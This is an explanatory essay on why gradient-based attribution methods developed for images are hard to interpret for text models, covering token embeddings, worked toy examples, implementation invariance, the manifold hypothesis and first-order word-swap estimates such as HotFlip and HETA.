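# Why small input changes are ill-defined for text, and what this does to gradient explanations designed for images

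## How images and sentences enter a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to examples. It might take a photograph and return a score for "dog", or take a film review and return a score for "positive". Gradient explanations are a family of methods that give each pixel or word a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to that score. They compute the attribution from the rate at which the score changes when that part of the input changes very slightly.

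Gradient explanations come largely from work on images. A photograph with one pixel made slightly brighter is still a photograph, but a slightly changed word is harder to picture. "Aunt" can become "uncle" or "aunts", but no English word lies a thousandth of the way from "aunt" to either. Language models convert words into lists of real numbers before computing anything else, and those numbers can change by a thousandth, so gradients can be calculated for text as they are for images. It is less clear what the gradients mean for text, and this depends a good deal on how each kind of input enters the network.

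### Gradients and saliency maps

Suppose a network gives a photograph a dog score of 5.00, and increasing the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 5.02. The score rises by twice as much as the pixel value, so the derivative of the score with respect to that value is about 2. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each number in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so its gradient has 150,528 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute derivatives for training, computes all the entries in one pass from the output back through the layers.

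Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into a picture. They began with the easy case of a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long vector and $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. Here the size of each weight in $w_c$ gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

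$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0)$$

where $w$ is now the gradient at $I_0$. The second term is the first-order estimate: multiply the gradient by the change in the input, and the product predicts the change in the output. The estimate is exact for a linear model and usually good for small steps. For large steps it comes with no guarantee.

A saliency map shows the gradient at each pixel of an image. Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. They interpreted pixels with high values as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this on a network trained on 1.2 million images with class labels but no object locations. In a 2013 object-localisation contest, boxes drawn from the network's saliency maps had an error rate of 46.4 per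 cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which was trained on locations.

So the maps carry real information about where objects are, but this doesn't mean they show what the network relied on. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It cites the example of an image classifier that sometimes labelled a husky a wolf because of the snow in the background. A map highlighting the snow would be faithful to that classifier, even though it would look wrong to most people.

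Gradients can miss important evidence in both images and text. When a picture contains plenty of evidence for "dog", a small change to any one piece of it may not change the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the pieces together produced the score. Zhang and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the reasons for measuring an input against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything interesting. For images the usual baseline is a black picture, and the integrated gradients method adds up gradients along a path from that baseline to the real input. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black picture, but padding tokens, which fill short texts out to a common length, are one candidate.

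### Pixels are discrete too

Stored images are discrete, as text is. Colour in the world varies continuously, as *Noise and Function* (2016) notes, and a camera has to round it to store it as a number. The usual format gives each of the three colour channels 8 bits, which makes 256 levels per channel and about 16.7 million possible colours per pixel. Such a file cannot hold a red level of 128.4, so the derivative with respect to a pixel also concerns changes that the file could not record.

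The discreteness of pixel values does little harm, because the levels are ordered and close together. Level 129 is only very slightly brighter than level 128, and any real value in the range rounds to a level at most half a step away. *The Turing Test for Telepresence* (2015) puts 24 bits per pixel near the limit of what human vision can distinguish. If each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers is shifted by a small fraction and then rounded, the result is a valid image file of the same scene. Most points in pixel space are far from any photograph and look like television static, but every point near a photograph is a version of that photograph.

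Two images that look the same to people can produce different outputs from a network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from the same fact about 8-bit storage and argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input. They then shifted every value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can hold, using the sign of a gradient to choose up or down for each value. This changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. They explained the effect with a linear model: if its weights have average size $m$, and $n$ inputs each move by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large when $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands.

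That result challenges the expectation that small changes have small effects. It casts much less doubt on the gradient, which correctly identified a direction in which the network was sensitive. The altered picture still shows the same thing, so a person can look at it and judge that the network got it wrong.

### From a sentence to vectors

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is small by current standards, but it processes text input in the usual way. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, used a form of byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent sequences into longer units. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

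Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through this procedure and gets ten numbers: 14862, 318, 616, 25949, 11, 523, 616, 2802, 318, 607. Both occurrences of "my" are 616, and the comma is 11. Spaces count as part of the token, so Hugging Face's software documentation page, *GPT-2*, gives 15496 for "Hello" at the start of a text and 18435 for the same word after a space. The numbers are labels, so token 617 is not a slightly larger version of token 616, and no token has the number 616.5.

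The next step turns each label into a vector. On paper this takes a one-hot vector $x$, a list of 50,257 entries with a 1 in the place of the token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies it by the embedding matrix $E$, a table with 50,257 rows and 768 columns in the smallest version of GPT-2:

$$e = E^T x$$

Since $x$ has a single 1, the multiplication selects one row of the table, called the token embedding, and most software reads that row directly instead of multiplying. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence and passes the sum to the first of twelve layers. The Alice phrase enters the first layer as ten vectors of 768 numbers each. After the last layer, the model computes 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token.

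Harbecke (2021) points out in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that one-hot vectors carry no information about which words resemble each other, because any two of them are equally far apart. Embeddings do carry such information. In the Calvin University demonstration, the embeddings that match " aunt" best, after its own, are those of " Aunt", " niece", " grandmother" and " uncle". But unlike two shades of red, which have other shades between them, "aunt" and "niece" may have no word between them in the vocabulary.

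### Where the derivative stops

Backpropagation runs this route in reverse. Every step from the output score back through the twelve layers to the embeddings is arithmetic on real numbers and has a derivative. The step before the embeddings, choosing a row in the table, has no derivative because a token number cannot increase by a tiny amount. Zhang and colleagues list this first among the obstacles to gradient explanations of text. They handle it in the usual way, by stopping at the embeddings and differentiating with respect to them. For the Alice phrase, this gives ten rows of 768 derivatives.

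These derivatives describe what happens when an embedding moves slightly in some direction, but almost every point it could move to corresponds to no token. At each position in the text, only 50,257 points in the 768-dimensional space are token embeddings. A pixel has 16.7 million valid points in only three dimensions, so every colour has a storable colour very close to it. Covering 768 dimensions even crudely, with one point for each combination of "low half" and "high half" along every axis, would take $2^{768}$ points, a number with 232 digits.

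Rounding a non-token point to the nearest token does not help either, because the result is the original word or a different one. Since the vocabulary is finite, there is a minimum distance between any two distinct valid inputs. Harbecke uses this gap to argue that gradient explanations lack a theoretical justification for text.

The network itself can process vectors that are not in the table. The Hugging Face library lets a user skip the table and feed in any vectors of the right length, and the model returns scores for them as it would for a sentence. But these inputs may be out of distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, in which case its training gives no reason to expect sensible scores.

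We cannot judge how serious this is by counting points. Embeddings shift during training, so the layers above them have processed vectors that no longer belong to any token. The library's default settings for GPT-2 also apply dropout to the embeddings at a rate of 0.1, which sets a random tenth of the entries to zero at each training step. A model trained with those settings has processed many non-token points, though of a particular kind. Experiments are needed to find out how it behaves at others.

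### One score from 768 derivatives

A reader wants one number per word, and the gradient supplies hundreds. Images pose the same problem on a small scale, with three derivatives per pixel, each belonging to a colour that anyone can name. The individual dimensions of an embedding have no such meaning, so it is less obvious how to combine them. Write $g$ for the vector of derivatives at one token and $e$ for its embedding. Three kinds of reduction are common:

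- **A norm of $g$**, its overall size. Zhang and colleagues add up the squared derivatives, which ranks words exactly as the L2 norm (the vector's ordinary length) does. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The L2 norm is the rate at which the output changes in the steepest direction from this token. It is never negative, so it cannot separate words that support an output from words that count against it.
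- **The sum or mean of the entries of $g$**. This does have a sign. It corresponds to raising all 768 numbers by the same amount, a direction with no special significance in embedding space.
- **The dot product $e \cdot g$**, or "gradient times input", which *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives, in absolute value, as an alternative to the norm. It is the first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

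The dot product of the gradient and a word's embedding is also the derivative with respect to the single 1 in the word's one-hot vector, as *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) notes. Lowering that entry from 1 to 0.99 shrinks the whole embedding by one per cent, so the score describes the effect of making the word 99 per cent present. This at least concerns the word itself, although a word in a real text cannot be partly present.

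The reductions can disagree even in a toy case. Here are two words with invented two-dimensional embeddings:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aunt | (3, −3) | (0.1, 0.2) | 4.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| mother | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 1.4 | 2 | −3 |

"Aunt" matters three times as much as "mother" when importance is measured by the norm, but not at all when it is measured by the sum. The dot product, like the sum, makes "mother" more important, but gives it the opposite sign from the sum.

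In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) found the same thing in trained networks. They assembled artificial medical documents from sentences in hospital notes and labelled a document "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated, so they knew which words decided each label. They trained four LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time, and checked how many of the deciding words were among the top-scoring ones. For one network, the dot product recovered 50.2 per cent of them, the L2 norm 38.2 and the sum 33.5. The dot product recovered the most in all four networks, and it often gave a word the opposite sign from the sum. These percentages measure faithfulness only roughly, because the network, which classified 92 per cent of documents correctly, may not have relied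 on exactly the words in the rule. But all three reductions started from the same derivatives, so the differences between their results are due to the reduction alone.

A gradient explanation also depends on whether one differentiates a token's logit, its probability or its log-probability. The logit is the language model's raw score for the token, and a further calculation turns the logits for the whole vocabulary into probabilities. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) remarked that nobody seemed to have measured what difference this choice makes. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) has since compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order. It found 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability. The last figure is odd for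 a plain gradient, because the gradients of probability and log-probability differ only by a positive factor common to all the tokens, which cannot change their order. It presumably reflects a method that combines gradients from more than one point.

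## The plain gradient: a derivative taken where there is no text

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that gradient explanations had mostly been used on older language models, such as Google's BERT (2018), because text is discrete. But *GrAInS* (2025) uses the plain gradient, among other methods, to find influential tokens in newer models, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also applies gradients to them, so it still matters what gradients mean in these models.

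Someone who can only enter text into a model cannot compute a gradient. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) concludes that infinitesimal changes are undefined in this setting, and that the smallest available change is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour. With access to the embeddings, the derivative exists, but Harbecke argues that it still should not be used to explain a text model.

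### Harbecke's argument

Suppose texts have a maximum length and shorter ones are padded with zeros, so that each text becomes a point in $\mathbb{R}^n$. Let $S$ be the set of these points, which are the valid inputs. If the vocabulary is finite, so is $S$. There is therefore a minimum distance between distinct points in $S$, and every text has a neighbourhood that contains no other text.

Harbecke then writes $p_{data}(x)$ for the probability that $x$ occurs as an input for the task in real use, not merely in some dataset. Only points in $S$ can occur, so the probability is zero at every other point, including every point in the neighbourhood of a text except the text itself.

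A derivative is a statement about exactly those points. For one coordinate $i$ of the input, with $u_i$ the unit step along it,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + h\,u_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for a real text, but for every small enough $h$ the point $x + h\,u_i$ has probability zero, so the network will never have to process it. Harbecke concludes that the network's behaviour there is meaningless. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, had already proposed the rule that a text model should be analysed only at inputs that could occur. Their method follows this rule by replacing whole words.

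The claims about $S$ and $p_{data}$ are ordinary mathematics and hold for any model with a fixed vocabulary. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a function's behaviour at inputs it never receives can't help explain its behaviour at the inputs it does receive. That isn't true in general, since the slope of a straight line at any point describes the whole line. Harbecke concedes that local behaviour can indicate global behaviour, especially in a well-regularised function, meaning roughly one that training has kept from changing erratically. He adds that nobody should assume this without checking the model.

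### Two models that agree on every text

A small example shows what goes wrong without the check. A language has two words, "New" and "York", and a model should output 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Each word has one coordinate, $x$ for "New" and $y$ for "York", which is 0 if the word is absent and 1 if it is present. Model A computes $xy$ and model B computes $xy^2$.

| Text | $x$ | $y$ | Model A: $xy$ | Model B: $xy^2$ |
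|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| York | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New York | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The language has only these four texts, and the models agree on all of them. The gradient of A is $(y,\ x)$ and the gradient of B is $(y^2,\ 2xy)$. For the text "New York", these are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. So a gradient explanation gives the two words equal credit in model A, but gives "York" twice as much credit as "New" in model B. The difference comes entirely from points that correspond to no text, such as $(1, 0.99)$, where A outputs 0.99 and B outputs about 0.98.

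The gradient can differ by any amount. Consider the family of models

$$f_c(x, y) = xy + c\,xy(y - 1)$$

The second term is zero whenever $y$ is 0 or 1, so every member of the family agrees with model A on all four texts. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is $(1,\ 1 + c)$. Setting $c = 1$ gives model B. With $c = -1$, "York" appears not to matter, and with $c = -3$ it appears to count against the output. For any finite set of texts in any number of dimensions, we can likewise add a function that is zero at every text but has any gradient we choose there, so a model's outputs on text alone place no limit on its gradient.

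Knowing something about the model's shape does limit what the gradient can be. If we knew the model was linear, with the form $ax + by + k$, its outputs on three of the texts would fix $a$ and $b$, which make up the gradient. For a model that is only approximately linear, suppose the slope along the line between two texts a distance $d$ apart changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The first-order estimate of the difference between their outputs is then wrong by at most $Md^2/2$. In model B, the slope along $y$ changes at a rate of 2 and the distance is 1, so the bound is 1. The gradient predicts that deleting "York" lowers the score by 2, but the score falls by 1, so the actual error is also 1.

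The distance matters because the bound contains its square. Neighbouring levels of a pixel are 1/255 of the range apart, and over such a small step even a strongly curved function is close to a line. The distance between two word embeddings depends on training and need not be small. Over a large step, the first-order estimate can be badly wrong even for a smooth function. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of $\log(1 + e^z)$, a curve with no jumps or wiggles, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. At $z = -6$ its slope is about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate for raising $z$ by 8 is an increase of 0.02, but the function rises by 2.1.

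Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a related result that is not restricted to text. They start from a classifier that gives one label when its score is positive and another when it is negative. They take an unrelated function, shift it up wherever the first label applies and down wherever the second does, and join the pieces near the boundaries. The new classifier gives the original labels on every input but has the unrelated function's gradient almost everywhere. Their theorem concerns only labels, and the two classifiers' scores still differ. In the two-word language, even identical scores do not determine the gradient.

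These functions are constructed, but Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that trained text classifiers can make nearly identical predictions and have very different gradients.

### Implementation invariance

The example bears on implementation invariance, a condition that many researchers use to judge explanation methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, however differently they compute them. Their axiom requires that equivalent networks always receive identical attributions. They argue that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so how the network is built is irrelevant. Training may also reach either of two sets of parameters that represent the same function, depending on the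 random starting values, and it would be odd if the two sets gave different explanations.

Plain gradients satisfy the axiom of implementation invariance. A function's derivative depends only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same result whichever intermediate steps the network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as an advantage over DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that replace derivatives with finite differences, which do not generally obey the chain rule.

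Whether the gradient satisfies the axiom depends on what "all inputs" covers. Sundararajan and colleagues define a network as a function on $\mathbb{R}^n$, so equivalent networks must agree on every list of $n$ real numbers. Models A and B output 0.5 and 0.25 at $(1, 0.5)$, so they are not equivalent in this sense, and their different gradients do not break the axiom. If "all inputs" means all texts, A and B are equivalent and the gradient fails the axiom.

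The narrower reading suits the axiom's purpose better when a model only ever receives text. What such a model would do at half a "York" is a detail of its implementation, like the order in which it multiplies. Two training runs could end at A and B, and no test with text would tell them apart. For text, the axiom as Sundararajan and colleagues define it does not guarantee that models with the same behaviour get the same explanation, though an auditor who learns that gradients are implementation-invariant might reasonably expect that.

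The choice of coordinates is also part of the implementation. Suppose a third model stores "York" as 2 instead of 1 and halves the number before multiplying, so that it computes $xy/2$. Its gradient for "New York" is $(1, 0.5)$, which makes "York" look half as important as "New", although the model does the same calculation as A in different units. The dot product of gradient and embedding corrects for this, since $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. But if a model stores the absence of "York" as 1 and its presence as 2, and computes $x(y - 1)$, the dot product gives "York" 2 and "New" 1. Images have this problem too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites work by Kindermans and colleagues in which adding a constant to the input changed some saliency maps but not the network's output. However, an image format fixes the scale of pixel values before training, whereas the scale of an embedding is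 learned.

### Classifiers trained twice

No two real networks are known to agree on every possible text, but some agree often enough for a rough test. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on financial headlines, film reviews and short biographies. Each pair used the same pretrained language model, data and training schedule, and differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. Both classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the great majority of texts. For those texts, the researchers ranked the tokens by gradient norm in each classifier and compared the top quarters of the two rankings.

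They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. For plain gradients, the overlap between two classifiers trained for the same task averaged 68 per cent over 16 combinations of dataset and language model, or about four shared tokens in every five. As a control, they compared a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers were random and untrained. That overlap was 69 per cent, so the gradients of two trained classifiers were no more alike than those of a trained one and an untrained one.

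Non-token points don't explain all of this. Zafar and colleagues also tested SHAP, which scores words by removing them in various combinations and uses no derivatives. Its overlap between trained pairs was 65 per cent. Classifiers that agree on labels can still weigh words differently, in which case their explanations should differ too. The control separates the methods more clearly. SHAP's overlap with the untrained copy fell to 29 per cent, so its scores reflected the difference training had made. The gradient rankings barely reflected it, probably because they depended heavily on the lower layers, which the trained classifier and its untrained copy shared.

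*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) repeats the comparison with ten BERT models that started from different random values. Gradient methods were again less consistent across models than the paper's own method, which tracks how information from each token mixes with the rest from layer to layer. But that method ignores the classifier on top of the language model, which also varies between models, and this may partly explain its consistency.

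### The gradient as a fact about the network

A defender of gradients can answer that a network is a function on the whole embedding space, whatever inputs people give it, so its gradient at a text is a fact about the network like any other. Wang and colleagues mention that the first-order estimate is accurate close to the input and that the gradient depends on all of the model's parameters. On this view, the gradients of A and B should differ because B squares $y$ and A does not. An explanation that was the same for both would hide a real difference in what they compute.

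This does show that the gradient is not arbitrary. For a given network it has one correct value, which anyone with access to the embeddings can check by feeding in slightly altered vectors. It is also the right quantity for some purposes, such as editing the embedding table or feeding a model vectors that belong to no token. Anyone doing this needs to know what happens when an embedding changes, and for them A and B are different models.

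But a reader who sees "York" highlighted wants to know about the word. In both models, deleting either word takes the score from 1 to 0, and the squaring in model B never affects the score of a text because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The output of model B is twice as sensitive to small movements of the embedding of "York" as to those of "New", but the word "York" does not matter twice as much. Inferring a word's importance from this sensitivity requires the premise that the two are proportional. The premise holds automatically in a linear model with presence and absence coded as 1 and 0, but it needs evidence in any other model.

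### Photographs also leave the natural data

The comparison with images is a more serious problem for Harbecke's argument. He says that small perturbations of images still make sense, unlike those of text, and he treats the probability distribution of images as continuous. This is an idealisation, because stored images are also discrete. If zero probability were enough to make a derivative meaningless, gradient explanations of image files would be meaningless too.

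Rounding aside, most small changes to a photograph also make it less like the images a network is likely to be given. Many researchers believe that natural images lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At each image, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and remain natural, such as a slight thickening of the stroke in a handwritten 3. Random noise lies almost entirely outside the tangent space, so adding it moves the image off the surface.

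Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an image gradient lies in the tangent space. To know the manifold exactly, they trained a network to generate handwritten digits from ten adjustable numbers, so the digits lay on a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. They then trained a classifier on these digits, projected its gradients onto the tangent space and divided the length of each projection by the length of the gradient. The ratio averaged 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so at a ratio of 0.31 the part pointing out of the surface has 0.95 of the full length, which means that most of an ordinary image gradient, too, points towards pictures that would not occur.

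The theory for images also parallels Harbecke's. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the best possible classifier is uniquely defined on the data manifold but undefined elsewhere, because the probabilities needed to calculate it are zero or undefined there. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes that vision models, like models A and B, can make identical predictions on every natural input while their gradients differ in directions that lead off the manifold.

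Harbecke's version of the objection therefore proves too much. Bordt and colleagues would accept part of that consequence. They hold that the component of an attribution outside the tangent space does not count as an explanation, even if the model is highly sensitive to it, because an explanation must relate to both the data and the model. In their user study, participants comparing the two components judged the one inside the tangent space more structured in 580 of 600 trials. This is evidence about what people find orderly, but it does not establish what the model used.

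The problem is worse for text than for images. Natural images vary continuously in some directions, at least up to rounding, so two smooth models that agree on all natural images must also have the same derivatives along those directions. A text is an isolated point and has no such directions. Its tangent space has dimension zero, so every text gradient would score 0 on the measure of Bordt and colleagues, which is the share of the gradient that lies in the tangent space. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, raised that share from 0.31 to 0.68 on the digits. For text, there are no tangent directions with which training could align the gradient.

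The spacing of valid inputs also matters. The outputs at two neighbouring pixel levels determine the average slope between them, and the derivative can differ greatly from that average only if the function bends sharply within 1/255 of the range. For text, the outputs at two valid inputs also determine an average slope. Going from "New" to "New York" raises both $y$ and the score from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1 in both models. The slope is 1 throughout in model A, but in model B it rises from 0 to 2, and the gradient explanation reports the final value, 2.

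### Points that training has visited

Harbecke writes that a prediction function can never meet the vectors around a text. This is true of a finished model in normal use, but less so of a model in training, whose embeddings shift. Each step moves them a short way against the gradient of the loss:

$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

where $L$ is the loss, averaged over a batch of examples, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training thus uses derivatives at the embeddings all the time, and it would not work if they carried no information.

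The embeddings shift during training, but the layers above them change at every step too, so only earlier versions of the network processed the early positions. What those versions learned may carry over, but the finished network itself has processed only the positions from the last few steps, when the embeddings usually move very little. Each embedding has also moved along a single path through 768 dimensions, while the gradient covers every direction. The reply therefore shows that the area around a token is not wholly unfamiliar to the network, but leaves open whether the network's behaviour there tells us anything about words.

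Dropout covers more directions. At GPT-2's default rate, it removes about a tenth of an embedding's squared length, which moves the vector by about a third of its length. Training with dropout therefore exposes the model to many points around each word, but these lie some distance from the word, while the derivative describes only its immediate surroundings.

Training on still more noise of this kind, at every size, would constrain the network's behaviour near each word, but it would do so by training the network to ignore small changes. If the target output is 1 at "New York" and also at $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1, 1.1)$, the best fit is flat in that region and its gradient is zero. Srinivas and colleagues note that training with very small noise amounts to a penalty on the size of the gradient. For images, they argue, this penalty competes with the need to fit labels that vary along the manifold,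 so the gradient survives in the directions that distinguish one class from another. Texts are separate points, so there is no such competition close to a word. A flexible enough network could be flat around every token and change only in the gaps between them. Its gradient would then be zero for every word, including the ones that decide the output. Real networks have limited flexibility, and only measurements at non-token points can show how close they come to this.

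## Estimating a real word swap from the gradient

We can also use gradients to estimate how the output would change if one token were replaced with another. This kind of change makes sense for text because the original and altered sentences are both real inputs. We can run the model on both and compare the actual change in output with the estimate to measure how well the gradient predicts the effect of a word swap.

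### The HotFlip estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived the estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier fail. They worked with one-hot vectors. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1, so the swap is a vector with −1 in one place and 1 in another. If $J$ is the output of interest (in HotFlip, the classifier's loss), the first-order estimate of the change is

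$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The second form follows because the dot product of $g$ with a token's embedding gives the one-hot derivative for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the one in the text.

In the invented example from the table of reductions, "aunt" has the embedding (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient (3, −3). Replacing it with "mother", at (−2, −1), moves the embedding by (−2.1, −1.2), so the estimated change is $-2.1 \times 3 + 1.2 \times 3 = -2.7$. "Gradient times input" replaces "aunt" with a vector of zeros instead of "mother". No word has that embedding, so there is no sentence on which to check the result.

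The estimate is attractive because it takes little compute. The ten-token Alice phrase has 502,560 possible single-token swaps in GPT-2's vocabulary. Measuring them all takes one run of the model per swap, while estimating them all takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication by the embedding table. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats HotFlip as an explanation method as well as an attack, because the gradient used to select the swap also scores the tokens of the original sentence.

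Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on a news classifier that reads text character by character. In one report about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" at 57 per cent to "Sci/Tech" at 95 per cent. When they searched for combinations of flips, recomputing the gradient after each flip, they got the classifier to assign a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence to more than 90 per cent of texts. The gradient therefore carries usable information about real edits. But an attack succeeds if any of the highly ranked flips works, so its success is weak evidence that the estimates are the right size.

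They also compared two ways of training the classifier to resist attack. Without either, the attack succeeded on 98 per cent of texts. Training on embeddings shifted in harmful directions reduced this to 87 per cent, and training on real character flips reduced it to 69 per cent. The attack also used character flips, which favours the second method, but the results are still some evidence that what a network learns from embeddings that match no real token carries over only partly to real text.

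### From "great" to "awful"

A one-word example shows how badly the estimate can fail. Suppose embeddings have a single dimension, with "great" at 2 and "awful" at −1, and the model's score is $f(e) = \tanh(3e)$, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around zero and flattens out as the score nears −1 or 1. The score is almost exactly 1 for "great" and −0.995 for "awful", so replacing "great" with "awful" lowers the score by about 2.0.

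The derivative at "great" is $3(1 - \tanh^2 6)$, or about 0.00007. Multiplying by the step of −3 gives an estimated change of −0.0002, about 9,000 times too small. A gradient explanation would therefore report that "great" hardly matters, although the score depends on nothing else. Adding "good" at 1 and "fine" at 0 shows that the error can go either way:

| Swap | Step | Estimated change | True change |
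|---|---|---|---|
| great → awful | −3 | −0.0002 | −2.0 |
| awful → great | +3 | +0.09 | +2.0 |
| great → good | −1 | −0.00007 | −0.005 |
| fine → great | +2 | +6 | +1.0 |

The first two rows are for the same pair of words, yet the second estimate is 400 times the size of the first. The last estimate is impossible because the score always stays between −1 and 1.

This is called the saturation problem, and integrated gradients was one response to it. Explaining a different output sometimes avoids the problem. If we explain $3e$, the value before the curve is applied, the estimate is exact for every swap. This is one reason to explain a logit rather than a probability. But deep networks also have flattening functions inside their layers, and changing which output we explain doesn't remove those.

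Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error. For a step $\delta$ from embedding $a$,

$$f(a + \delta) - f(a) = f'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)\,\delta^2$$

where $f''$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and $\xi$ is some point between the two words. The first term is the estimate. The second is its error, the exact version of the earlier bound $Md^2/2$, and it grows with the square of the step.

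For an image, we can keep the error small by changing a pixel from black to white one level at a time and computing a new gradient at each level. With text, a user cannot shorten the gaps between tokens. Training could make the function closer to linear between tokens, but ordinary training on text is not designed to do this.

### Adding curvature

Estimating the error term from the curvature at the starting word improves the estimate but leaves it far too small. At "great" the curvature is about −0.00044, so the extra term is −0.0020 and the new estimate is −0.0022. This is ten times larger in magnitude than the first estimate, but still 900 times too small. The exact answer requires a curvature of −0.44, which the function has at about 0.84, between the two words. The curve is flat at "great", where its slope and curvature are both close to zero, so neither derivative there shows that the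 curve is steep elsewhere.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* builds an explanation method around second derivatives. Its starting point is a lemma about masking a set of tokens in a language model's input. Let $\Delta X$ be the change in the embeddings when the tokens are put back, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the next token's log-probability, including those that involve two tokens at once. The error of the first-order estimate is then exactly

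$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta X^{T} H(\xi)\, \Delta X\right|$$

This is the many-dimensional version of the error term above. The lemma also gives a lower bound based on the smallest curvature, but that bound holds only if the function curves the same way in every direction. If it curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, the two errors can cancel.

The method does not plug the Hessian into this formula. The attribution of token $i$ is

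$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $S_i$ measures the overall size of the second derivatives involving that token, $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked, and $M_i$ is the share of attention flowing from the token to the position of the prediction. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. The curvature term concerns no particular replacement word, and it comes from the actual input, not from the unknown point $\xi$ in the lemma. In a saturated region it can therefore miss the same effects as the gradient. The masking term can detect them, because it makes a finite change and runs the model again.

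For 2,000 examples, the HETA researchers replaced the internal contributions of highly ranked tokens with those from a reference run and measured the drop in the correct token's log-probability. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, they reported a rank correlation with these drops of 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for plain gradients. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.40.

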